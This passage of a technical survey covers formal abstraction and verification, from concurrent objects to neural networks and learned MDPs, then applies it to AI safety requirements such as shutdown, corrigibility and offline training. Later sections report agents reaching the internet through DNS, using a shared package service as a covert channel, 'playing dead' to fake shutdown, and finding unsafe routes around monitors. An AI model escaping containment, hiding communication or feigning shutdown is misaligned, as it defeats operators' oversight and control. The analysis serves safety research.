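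In this setting, a program has a hyperproperty if, under every deterministic scheduler, its set of runs has it. All hyperproperties carry over to the implementation, because the abstract object can produce every set of runs that the implementation can. This is consistent with the refinement paradox, because a scheduler that controls the choice between 0, 1 and h can always choose h, so the abstract program already leaks the secret.

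Attiya and Enea stated that strong observational refinement holds exactly when there is a forward simulation, in which each step of the implementation corresponds to a finite, possibly empty, sequence of abstract steps with the same calls and returns. The register with two loads has no forward simulation to the atomic one, because after both loads it can still return 1 or 2, whereas the atomic register has either fixed the result or can only return 2. Similarly, the preset vending machine could not simulate the free-choice machine, although both had the same runs.

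For many useful objects, no forward simulation to an atomic version exists, so the abstract model has to include the delayed choice. Attiya and Enea's example is an operation that reads a whole array while other threads change it. Their abstract version takes several instantaneous snapshots and returns any one of them. Ben Shimon and colleagues built similar models for registers, including a well-known one that computers simulate by exchanging messages.

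### The correction of 2021

Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found that forward simulation is not enough when runs can be infinite. In their counterexample, two threads each add a number to a shared variable once and store its previous value. If the addition is atomic, both threads eventually finish under every scheduler.

The implementation reads the variable, calculates the sum and tries to write it back. If the write fails, it starts again. The counterexample uses a particular version of these read and write instructions, in which a thread's write fails if the other thread has read the variable since the first thread's own read. A scheduler can therefore keep both threads busy forever:

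1. Thread 1 reads the variable, and then thread 2 reads it.
2. Thread 1 tries to write, fails because of thread 2's read, and reads again.
3. Thread 2 tries to write, fails because of thread 1's new read, and reads again.
4. The scheduler repeats steps 2 and 3.

A forward simulation still exists. It matches a successful write with the atomic addition, and matches reads and failed writes with no abstract step. On the endless run, no step of the loop has an abstract counterpart. The atomic object has no corresponding infinite run, because its scheduler must keep choosing possible steps, and these soon complete both additions. Divergence-blind simulations also allow an infinite run with no infinite abstract counterpart. The property that fails, "both threads eventually store their results", is an ordinary liveness property, and therefore also a liveness hyperproperty.

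Derrick and colleagues proved that a forward simulation guarantees strong observational refinement for infinite runs too if it meets a progress condition, which is like the condition for a ranking function. Whenever an empty sequence of abstract steps matches a step of the implementation, that step must lower the implementation's state in an order where states cannot keep decreasing forever.

Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, explain that the 2019 result covered only finite runs, and so only safety hyperproperties. They also show that the new condition is stricter than necessary, because an abstract object that can take internal steps forever can match an endless run of the implementation. They therefore require the order to decrease only when the abstract object cannot take internal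 steps forever, and prove that this weaker condition holds exactly when strong observational refinement does.

The retry loop meets the weaker condition if the abstract object also allows threads to back off and try again without limit. Or the engineer can keep the atomic object as the model and use instructions in which one thread's read does not make another's write fail. A write then fails only if another thread has succeeded, and the implementation meets even the stricter condition of 2021.

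## Abstracting learned systems, from 2019

The simulations in the last section relate programs that people wrote, so a person can find the matching steps by reading the code. A trained neural network consists of thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers have built abstract models of a network on its own, of the environment it acts in, and of a trained agent known only from samples of its behaviour. In each case, the relation between the abstract model and the concrete system is weaker than bisimulation, and in the last case it is not a simulation either.

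### A network as a function

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. Determining whether any input in a given range leads to a bad output is NP-complete even in simple cases, so a smaller network can be much faster to check.

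In 2019 Pavithra Prabhakar and Zahra Rahimi Afzal merged a network's neurons to make a smaller network whose weights are ranges instead of single numbers. In 2020 Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz used single weights, chosen so that the smaller network's output is always at least as high as the original's, so if the smaller network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original.

Suppose a network sets the delivery robot's speed from two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. It has three hidden neurons:

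h₁ = ReLU(2a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + 2b), h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

The speed is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃. On this range it equals a + b, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

Raising h₁ or h₂ raises the speed. To merge them, the 2020 method takes the larger of their two weights for each reading, which gives h = ReLU(2a + 2b), and adds their outgoing weights, 1 and 1. The new speed is 2h − 2h₃, which equals 2a + 2b. It lies between 1.6 and 2.4 and is never below the original speed. We can use the smaller network to prove that the speed is at most 2.5, but not that it is at most 2.

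A later method by Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff replaces the merged neurons with an interval. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 1.2 and 1.8, so together they contribute between 2.4 and 3.6. The abstract speed is any number in [2.4, 3.6] − 2h₃. Since h₃ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the speed lies between 0 and 2, which proves that it stays within the limit of 2. A speed of 2 is spurious because it would need h₁ and h₂ at their highest, which happens when both readings are high, and h₃ at its lowest, which happens when both are low. The interval is valid only for readings between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas the 2020 merge works for all non-negative readings.

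If a violation in the abstract network is spurious, the tool restores some of the merged neurons and tries again, as in counterexample-guided refinement.

The tools themselves can contain bugs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore designed a method that outputs a proof for an independent program to check. The proof has two parts:

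- The first part shows that the abstract network bounds the original. The checker receives both networks and goes through them layer by layer. It confirms that the weights of the remaining neurons are unchanged, and that each new interval equals the removed neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights. In the example, it would recompute 1 · [1.2, 1.8] + 1 · [1.2, 1.8] = [2.4, 3.6].
- The second part shows that the abstract network meets the requirement. An existing verifier, Marabou, can produce this part once each interval has been rewritten as a pair of inequalities.

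The checker does not have to compute which neurons to merge, so it can be simple and use exact arithmetic. Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give much shorter proofs. They have not yet implemented or tested the method.

All these methods establish that, for every input in a range, the abstract network's output bounds or contains the original network's output. A requirement of the form "no input in this range leads to an output in that set" therefore carries over, but a claim that some input does lead there may not. The relation covers only one evaluation of the network, so it cannot support a claim about what happens over time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become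 unsafe as small errors add up.

### A network in a loop with its environment

To prove temporal properties, an engineer also has to model how the environment responds to the network. Peper and colleagues do this for systems with a known neural controller by dividing the state space into cells. In 2022, Alessandro Abate, Alec Edwards and Mirco Giacobbe introduced another method, neural abstractions, which approximate the whole system's dynamics with a neural network that is easier to analyse. A ReLU network suits this purpose because it divides the state space into finitely many regions and is linear on each.

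Let f(x) be the real system's next state from x, and N(x) the network's prediction. N is a neural abstraction with error ε on a region X if f(x) and N(x) differ by at most ε in every coordinate, for every x in X. The abstract model is then

x′ = N(x) + d, where every coordinate of d is between −ε and ε.

At each step, d can take any such value, including f(x) − N(x), which gives exactly the real next state. Every real step inside X is therefore also an abstract step, so pairing each state with itself gives a simulation, and every universal property of the model carries over. The engineer must also prove that no run leaves X, since the error bound does not apply outside it.

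In approximate simulation, ε limits the distance between matched runs at every step. Here the matched runs are identical, but the model has extra runs, which can spread out over time. Suppose ε is 0.01 m and N predicts that the robot's distance from its dock halves at every step. The choices of d can then move a run at most 0.02 m from the prediction, however long the run lasts. If N predicted that the distance doubles instead, a run could be 10.23 m from the prediction after ten steps.

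The same example shows how a liveness property can hold for the real robot but fail in the model. If the real robot halves its distance exactly, it gets from 1 m to within 0.01 m of the dock in seven steps. But the model allows the distance to stay at 0.02 m forever, since each step can halve it to 0.01 m and then add d = 0.01 m. The model can still be used to prove that the robot eventually comes within 0.03 m.

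A low error on test data is not enough for this argument, because the bound has to hold at every point of X. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, prove the bound as follows:

1. Divide X into boxes.
2. In each box, replace f with a linear function plus an interval that covers the remaining error.
3. Use Marabou to search the box for a point where N could differ from f by more than ε. If there is none, the box is certified.
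4. If Marabou finds such a point, compare N with f itself there. A real violation is a counterexample. If the violation is spurious, cut the box in half and repeat.

The method splits a box along the variable that contributes most to the error of the linear function. It treats each output separately, so an output that depends linearly on the state may need only one box.

Earlier work used a solver, dReal, that reasons about the nonlinear equations directly. The table compares running times for networks with three layers of 64 neurons, on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory:

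| System | State variables | New method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 95 s | over 1 hour |

Mathiesen and colleagues also tested a network that predicts the next 50 states of a system at once. Its mean squared error on test data was 0.002, but the method found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded the limit of 0.1. The method certified 99.03% of the region in under three minutes. The model is therefore an over-approximation only for runs that stay in the certified part.

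Their largest test compared two networks. The first had 4.2 million parameters and had learned the motion of the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic three-variable system, from recorded runs. The second imitated the first with about 67,000 parameters. With ε = 0.6, the comparison took 89 hours and 13 minutes and went through 3.5 million boxes. A certificate of this kind relates the small network only to the large one, so the large network may still differ from the physical system it learned from.

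### A policy distilled into a small MDP

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error, and the engineer may know the environment only from recorded steps. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) use these records to learn an MDP small enough for a model checker to analyze.

Their method trains an encoder, a latent MDP and a new policy together. The encoder maps each real state to one of finitely many latent states, written as strings of bits. Some bits store the labels, so each real state has the same labels as its latent state. The latent MDP gives the probabilities of moving between latent states. The new policy takes only latent states as input and imitates the original policy. The guarantees apply to this distilled policy, so it has to replace the original in the real environment.

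The encoder and the model were hard to train at first. In one run, the encoder mapped every state of a pole-balancing task to one of two latent states. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) avoided this collapse with a training objective that includes the error terms that appear in the guarantee, and it distilled policies up to ten times faster.

The transition loss L measures the latent MDP's prediction error. The error at each real step is the fraction of probability on which the model's prediction and the true distribution over the next latent state disagree. L is the average of this error over the steps the distilled policy takes in the long run.

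The loss limits the error in discounted probabilities, in which reaching a target after t steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1. Let D be the average difference between this value in the real environment and in the latent MDP, again over the steps the policy takes. The difference has two sources:

- The model may predict the wrong next latent state. Values lie between 0 and 1, so this adds at most γL on average.
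- The value of the next state may itself be wrong. The next state is also a typical state of the long run, so this adds at most γD on average.

So D ≤ γL + γD, and therefore

D ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

The published experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes the bound 99 times the loss. The table gives the measured losses from 2023, the resulting bounds, and the discounted probability of failure that the model checker computed in the latent MDP:

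| Task | State variables | Latent states | Measured loss | Bound on D | Failure in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds gives information about the real failure rate. The loss would have to be about 0.0005 to keep the bound below 0.05.

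The true losses may be smaller than the measured ones. The estimate averages 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that came next. A perfect model of a fair coin would score 0.5, although its true loss is 0. The measurements don't show how much of each measured loss comes from such randomness rather than from mistakes in the model.

The guarantee about visited states is a bound that holds only with a stated confidence, because the loss L is estimated from samples. By a standard inequality, about 33,400 steps are enough to estimate L to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in L changes the bound by 0.99. Estimating the bound to within 0.01 would take about 330 million steps.

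L is also an average, so it hardly reflects rare states. If the model is completely wrong about states that make up one in 10,000 steps, they add at most 0.0001 to the loss. Delgrange and colleagues bound the difference in value between two states that share a latent state, but the bound is inversely proportional to how often the policy visits each of them. In a continuous environment, the probability of visiting any exact state is usually 0, which leaves the bound undefined.

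A different policy visits different states. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. A policy chosen by searching the model for the best one will probably send the robot through the shortcut, where the measured loss does not guarantee that the model is accurate.

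Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, proved a bound that still holds after a small change of policy, provided the new policy multiplies no action's probability by 1/γ or more. At γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise from 0.5 to about 0.505. The bound covers the total reward from the start of an episode and grows with the average episode length.

The training algorithm based on this theorem discourages larger changes but does not prevent them. Across 57 Atari games, it scored higher than PPO, a standard algorithm. A variant that trained its policy on runs simulated by the learned model made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than PPO's.

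As γ approaches 1, discounted probabilities approach ordinary ones, but the bound γL/(1 − γ) grows without limit unless L is exactly 0. The method therefore gives no guarantee for undiscounted properties without a time bound, such as "the robot never fails" or "the robot eventually docks". A low discounted probability of failure can also hide a high ordinary one. If a robot is certain to fail at step 500, its discounted probability of failure at γ = 0.99 is only 0.0066.

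If the system starts in a state typical of its long-run behavior, the error for properties decided within k steps is at most kL, the same bound as for ordinary Markov chains. With LunarLander's measured loss of L = 0.131, the bound stays below 1 only up to seven steps.

The latent MDP is also not an over-approximation, because a real step may have probability 0 in the model as long as it is rare enough on average. The ACTL* theorem therefore does not apply. The method establishes something closer to a small average bisimulation distance. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the existing notions of this kind as fragmented. It proposes a common definition that covers invariants, value functions and bisimulation, and gives general results on what transfers.

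### Current limits and language models

Most tools for verifying trained policies analyse a single decision. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on policies that are fully connected ReLU networks, for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, CartPole and LunarLander. Tools that propagate bounds through the network handled many checks faster than exact solvers.

Finding all the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision is harder. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method that never includes safe inputs covered 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. A statistical method covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

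There is no standard benchmark for properties over several steps. Marzari and colleagues explain that over-approximations become less precise as the time horizon grows, and that combining the system with an automaton for an LTL formula can make it exponentially larger.

A policy with memory bases its decisions on a hidden state that summarizes earlier inputs. An over-approximation may include hidden states that no real history can produce, and it is hard to tell that a counterexample relying on one of them is spurious.

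Very little work exists on abstracting large language models. These models are transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from a whole sequence of inputs. The survey's only entry for transformers is a robustness check for a single evaluation, rated there as not ready for use on trained policies. The survey lists no abstract model of a language model that preserves temporal properties. One obstacle is that many verification methods require piecewise linear networks, and attention is not piecewise linear. Another is that the output depends on a history of varying length.

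Size is a further problem. The 89-hour comparison involved a network with 4.2 million parameters and three inputs. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 42,000 times as many, and reads up to 2,048 tokens at once. Zekri and colleagues derived a Markov chain that describes language models exactly, but it has far too many states to check.

Distillation into a latent MDP needs only samples, so in principle an engineer could try it on a language model of any size. The guarantee would be an average over the sampled conversations. A user who deliberately writes unusual prompts could put the model in states that the sample hardly covers.

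Delgrange proposes that language models instead write the abstract models. When an agent meets an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a small program describing how that part of the world behaves, and a model checker would test the program against the specification. Any counterexamples would go back to the language model, which would try again. The model checker can prove that the program meets the specification, but someone must still show that the program over-approximates the real environment before the result carries over.

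## AI safety requirements and abstraction, from 2024

Laboratories and researchers usually state AI safety requirements in ordinary language. An engineer has to write these requirements in logic before finding out which of them a proof about an abstract model can establish.

Two of the requirements below come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes how the company contains its strongest models from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The other requirements are common in research on AI safety and fairness. The verdicts in the last column assume that the real system cannot get stuck.

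| Requirement | In logic | Does a proof on an over-approximation carry over? (derived here from the theorems) |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access during training | AG(training → ¬online) | yes |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order | AG(late → ¬output), where "late" means that a halt order has stood for more than 35 seconds | yes, if the model keeps time |
| After a halt order, the system eventually stops | AG(halt → AF stopped) | yes, but spurious loops often make it false in the model |
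| Operators can always still shut it down | AG EF off, or a version with strategies | no |
| Small changes to the input do not change the decision | ∀π ∀π′ (similar inputs → same decision) | yes, if the model keeps the inputs and decisions exact enough |
| Applicants who differ only in a protected trait get the same decision | ∀π ∀π′ (same other traits → same decision) | yes, on the same condition |
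| Two groups have nearly equal approval rates | a comparison of averages over all runs | no |
| The system does not try to prevent shutdown | none, until someone defines "try" | the theorems may not apply |

Robustness and equal treatment of individuals are hyperproperties with only ∀ quantifiers, so they still hold when runs are removed. Approval rates can change, because they are averages over runs.

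### Offline training and the 35-second limit

"No internet access during training" is an invariant, the easiest kind of requirement to transfer. But the theorem requires the model to include every real step, and engineers can overlook some. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a search task in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, connects the incident with calls by US lawmakers for AI "kill switches".

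If an engineer had modelled the training network without DNS, "never online" could have been true in the model and false in reality. Such a model is not an over-approximation, so the theorem does not apply to it. In an earlier incident in July, OpenAI's models used an internal service for software packages as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated, and reached the internet through the same service. A model that treated the agents as separate components would have omitted this shared storage. Graf and Loiseaux's example of a shared variable has the same fault.

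The 35-second limit is also a safety property, since an output in the 36th second already proves a violation. But the result carries over only if the model tracks time. The delay arises because OpenAI's servers check whether a job may run and then cache the answer for a while. If a model merges all ages of the cached answer into one state, that state has a loop, so the limit fails in the model and the engineer learns nothing about the real system. If the model moves in one-second steps and the real system can take the full 35 seconds, the model needs at least 36 states, for the same reason that the delivery robot's model needed 82. A stutter quotient would be worse, because it could shorten the whole wait to a single step.

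OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops these jobs. The system also halts model output if Control Room fails. One way to build such a system is to let a server produce output only if it has received permission in the last 35 seconds. The requirement then becomes an invariant about the server's own records, and it holds even if a halt order is lost. The 35-second limit does not cover the time before someone decides to stop the job.

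### Compliance and control

The requirement "operators can always still shut it down" has more than one meaning. Suppose an assistant can either obey or ignore each halt order. It satisfies the CTL formula AG EF off because at every point it could still obey, even though it may ignore every order forever. Operators presumably want a strategy that leads to shutdown whatever the assistant does, which ATL can express.

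Neither AG EF off nor the version with strategies carries over from an over-approximation, as the example of the robot that jammed at charge 57 showed. An engineer can use must transitions in a proof of AG EF off. The version with strategies requires a relation that is both an alternating simulation and an ordinary simulation, because operators must have a strategy at every state the real system can reach.

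A universal requirement is easier to transfer: "whenever operators press the switch, the system is off within 35 seconds". But this is also true of a system that never lets anyone press the switch. Research on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's openness to correction, therefore treats these as separate conditions. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015:

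- The agent shuts down when asked.
- It does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button.
- It does not try to press the button itself.
- Any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi treats the existence of a working switch as a basic fact about a state. The switch is "functional" in a state if the agent shuts down after waiting there and then receiving an "off" order. "The switch is always functional" is an invariant, so a proof of it on an over-approximation carries over to the real system. The remaining difficulty is checking the label, since every concrete state in a group labelled "functional" must have a functional switch. A state that jams, such as charge 57, could no longer share a group with states that do not.

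The requirement that an agent not try to prevent shutdown is harder to express. Two agents may behave identically on every run, one because it has no reason to resist and the other because it never gets the opportunity, so no formula about their runs can distinguish them. Nayebi's definition for longer interactions replaces "trying" with two conditions: no move may disable, hide or press the switch, and no move may raise the expected loss of human control more than doing nothing would. The first condition is an invariant. The second compares the agent's action with one it did not take, so no single run can violate it.

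### Shutdown times in similar environments

Another way to study incentives is to consider every policy that a given reward function would favour. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) apply this approach to shutdown in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They ask whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one environment will also not resist it in a similar one, for example when it moves from testing to real use. They chose shutdown because an agent that seeks power will avoid being shut down, on almost any definition of power-seeking.

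The environment is an MDP with rewards and a discount factor γ. Some of its states are "safe", and an agent that enters a safe state can never leave the safe set. The engineer decides which states count as safe, for example those where the agent has switched off or has handed control to people for the rest of the run.

The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward. A policy is ε-optimal if, from every state, its value is less than ε below the best possible. An MDP is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy takes at most N steps on average to reach a safe state from any starting state. This definition covers any agent that is good enough at earning the reward, so the engineer needs to know the reward function but not the agent's policy.

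To compare two MDPs, Gunter and colleagues use a version of the distances by Ferns and colleagues. For a state s of one and a state t of the other,

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r′(t, a)| + c_T · W(s, t, a) ].

Here r and r′ are the immediate rewards, and W is the smallest average distance between matched next states, as in the distance for Markov chains. The positive weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. The distance between the MDPs is less than δ if every state in each MDP is less than δ away from some state in the other.

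The theorem states that if an MDP M is (N, ε)-safe, there is a number δ between 0 and 1, depending on M, such that another MDP M′ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe whenever

- the distance between M and M′ is less than δ, and
- every unsafe state of M′ is more than √δ away from every safe state of M′.

So if the expected time to shutdown is at most N in the first environment, it is at most N + 1 in the second, though for a smaller set of policies. The proof has five steps:

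1. Merge the bisimilar states of M. This does not change the longest expected time to shutdown.
2. If δ is small enough, each state of M′ is close to exactly one merged state.
3. The best achievable values in the two MDPs are then close, so a policy within ε/2 of the best in M′ corresponds to one within ε of the best in M.
4. The transition probabilities of corresponding states differ by at most √δ, because states that do not correspond are far enough apart.
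5. The expected time to shutdown is a sum over k of the probability that the agent is still outside the safe states after k steps. For small δ, this sum changes by at most 1.

The permitted change can be very small. Suppose the agent has one unsafe state, from which it shuts down with probability 1/N at each step, so shutdown takes N steps on average. The average stays at or below N + 1 only if the probability falls by no more than 1/(N(N + 1)). This limit is about 0.009 for N = 10 and about one in a million for N = 1,000.

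Gunter and colleagues list further limits. An agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it shuts down soon enough on average. Any MDP also becomes safe by their definition if every step gets an extra 1/N chance of shutdown. This hardly changes the environment for large N and is not a real solution. They consider near-optimal agents for real-world goals extremely unlikely, though such agents may be achievable in constrained settings such as chess. Computing the distance between two MDPs with 1,000 states each also takes more than 10¹⁶ operations per action in the worst case.

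They prove a second theorem for agents with a fixed policy, such as a language model. Its states are the model's internal representations of its input, together with facts about the world that the model cannot see, and its actions are the tokens it can produce. A small change to the environment can suddenly raise the probability of reaching a safe state, by opening a path that did not exist before, but cannot suddenly lower it. For small enough changes, the fall in probability is less than the size of the change multiplied by

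N(N + 1) · (number of safe states),

where N is 1/(1 − λ) and λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix on the unsafe states that can still reach safety, measures how slowly the agent leaves them. With N = 1,000 and one safe state, the multiplier is about a million. The size of the change also depends on the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. Gunter and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish testing from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart. At least engineers can measure that gap directly.

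### Playing dead

The condition that safe and unsafe states must be far apart is necessary. Gunter and colleagues show this with an agent that "plays dead". In the original MDP, the agent ends in an "off" state, where it stays forever and earns nothing. They add one new state and redirect every step that used to lead to "off" to this new state. There, the agent can choose an action that earns a tiny reward δ and, with probability δ, takes it back to a state where it can earn more. Otherwise it stays there.

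For small δ, the two MDPs are very close. But in the new one no step leads to "off", so the expected time to shutdown rises from at most N to infinity. Near-optimal agents seem to shut down as before but later resume. With δ = 0.001, the agent stays in the new state for 1,000 steps on average, so a test that observes 100 steps there will miss the escape in about 90% of cases. Gunter and colleagues compare this with "playing dead" by digital organisms in computer evolution experiments.

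The distance is small because it discounts the future, as with the robot that left its safe area once in a thousand steps. To rule out such states, an engineer must already know that nothing in the new environment closely resembles shutdown without being shutdown. If the new environment is the real world, that may be as hard to establish as the theorem's conclusion.

### What an algorithm can decide

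"The agent never violates corrigibility" carries over from any over-approximation in which it holds, if its conditions can be written as facts about states, but there may be no way to find such an over-approximation. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program P, an agent can be built that simulates P, takes a forbidden action if P halts, and does nothing else. An algorithm that could decide whether every such agent will misbehave could also decide whether every program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

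The proof requires agents with unlimited memory. If a system has a fixed, finite memory, an algorithm could in principle visit every state. Many particular programs with infinitely many states also have proofs, as the countdown program does. Nayebi considers arbitrary agents because an attacker might rewrite a safe agent into one that nobody has designed or checked.

The question becomes decidable for only the first H steps, because an algorithm can then check every run of that length. Nayebi states the stronger result that, for moderate H, a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is 0. Taken literally, this seems too strong. An agent could toss a coin n times, check whether the results satisfy some logical formula with n variables, and misbehave if they do. Its probability of misbehaving is 0 exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.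 A fast test would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, and most computer scientists believe that no fast randomized algorithm for it exists.

Randomly sampled runs of length H can support a weaker claim, namely that violations are rare, with a stated confidence.

Nayebi also proposes an agent that is corrigible by design and pursues five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves that, for a single round of interaction, the best policy for these goals meets the conditions that apply. Another theorem bounds the probability of a violation over several rounds, even if the agent has learned its goals imperfectly.

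The bound for several rounds can apply only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, because the theorem requires the safety margin for the fourth goal to be more than eight times that goal's weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), and the margin is smaller than the weight. With such a low γ, a reward two rounds away counts for at most a little over 1% of its value, and the bound grows more than ninefold with each additional round.

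### What the labels mean

A preservation theorem carries over only properties that can be expressed using the basic facts. "Docked" is easy to define for a robot, but "online" is harder. An engineer who labelled a state "online" only when a program had opened an ordinary web connection would have missed the agent that used DNS, even with an exact model of every step.

In Nayebi's framework, an agent is truthful if everything it asserts is true. This definition assumes that each message belongs to a formal language whose basic predicates describe the state of the world and the agent's observations, and that each message comes with the set of situations in which it is true. "The door is locked" fits these assumptions well, but "This plan is in your interest" fits only if someone first defines a person's interest as a predicate on states. An agent also counts as truthful if it says nothing or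 if it misleads people with carefully selected true statements.

Whether an act is deceptive depends on what the agent believes and what it wants the listener to conclude. A complete description of the system would include every number inside the network, but no one has a formula that identifies deception from those numbers. Whether an act is harmful may depend on consequences long after the run and on disputed values. If an abstract state has the label "harmless" and the concrete states have no corresponding predicate, requiring related states to have the same labels is meaningless.

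Gunter and colleagues face the same problem when they define safe states. They suggest one could require the agent to shut down within five minutes of deployment, or without having created any agents elsewhere. Checking the time limit requires only a clock, but they note that the creation of other agents may be hard to quantify in practice.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence, as an aspiration, and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A proof about an abstract model could form part of a safety case, but the rest of the case would have to show that the model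 includes every step the real system can take and that its labels are correct for that system.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Engineers who apply formal methods to language-model agents face the labelling problem from the start, when they translate a requirement into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies published between 2022 and 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Such translations are usually grammatical, so a tool will accept them. A proof may then be correct and carry over to the real system, but for a requirement that nobody intended.

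Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, such as calls to software tools, and a safety property as a temporal formula about that sequence. On a finite plan, "eventually" means "before the plan ends", so a finished plan can violate even a liveness formula. For example, a checker can test whether an agent that opens a customer's account closes it by the end of the plan, but it cannot test anything the agent does afterwards.

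The most mature way to enforce such properties is to monitor the agent as it runs and block unsafe actions. In one study of household agents, this reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. However, the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In a study of agents that use software tools to carry out transactions, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". No method in their review was simultaneously sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirement and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

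Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas. They expect further studies to change the figures substantially. Their systematic search ended in May 2026, so the figures may not apply to models released since.

### Deadlines instead of "eventually"

Since bounded safety properties transfer well, engineers have good reason to replace "the system eventually stops" with "the system stops within 35 seconds". They can prove the second requirement using a finite over-approximation, without a ranking function or a fairness assumption, and a monitor can detect a violation as soon as it happens. The deadline is also closer to what operators need, because a system that stops after a hundred years satisfies "eventually". Small errors in the model's probabilities also affect the result less when there is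 a time limit.

There are two ways to add a time limit to a requirement. "Every halt order takes effect within 35 seconds" limits each response but covers the whole life of the system. It carries over to the real system, although Nayebi's argument implies that no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is true. "Nothing forbidden happens in the first 1,000 steps" is always decidable but doesn't cover later steps. For example, an agent that plays dead with δ = 0.001 is still waiting after 1,000 steps in more than a third of runs.

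Someone also has to choose and justify the deadline. A system that is safe enough will fail the requirement if the deadline is too short. If the deadline is too long, a system can do harm in the meantime and still meet the requirement. For example, an agent with internet access can send a lot of data in 35 seconds.

Some requirements lose part of their meaning in the translation. "Operators can always still shut it down" becomes a condition on what happens after they press the switch, plus an invariant that the switch works. The usefulness of that invariant depends on how well "works" is defined. A ban on listed acts of resistance can replace "it does not try to prevent shutdown", but the ban misses any unlisted method and does not show what the agent would do if one became available. Adding a deadline does not turn equal approval rates into a property of single runs.

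A system can also satisfy bounded safety properties without being useful. A computer that nobody switches on never goes online and produces no output after a halt order. Gunter and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that earns negative rewards until it shuts down. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but does no work.
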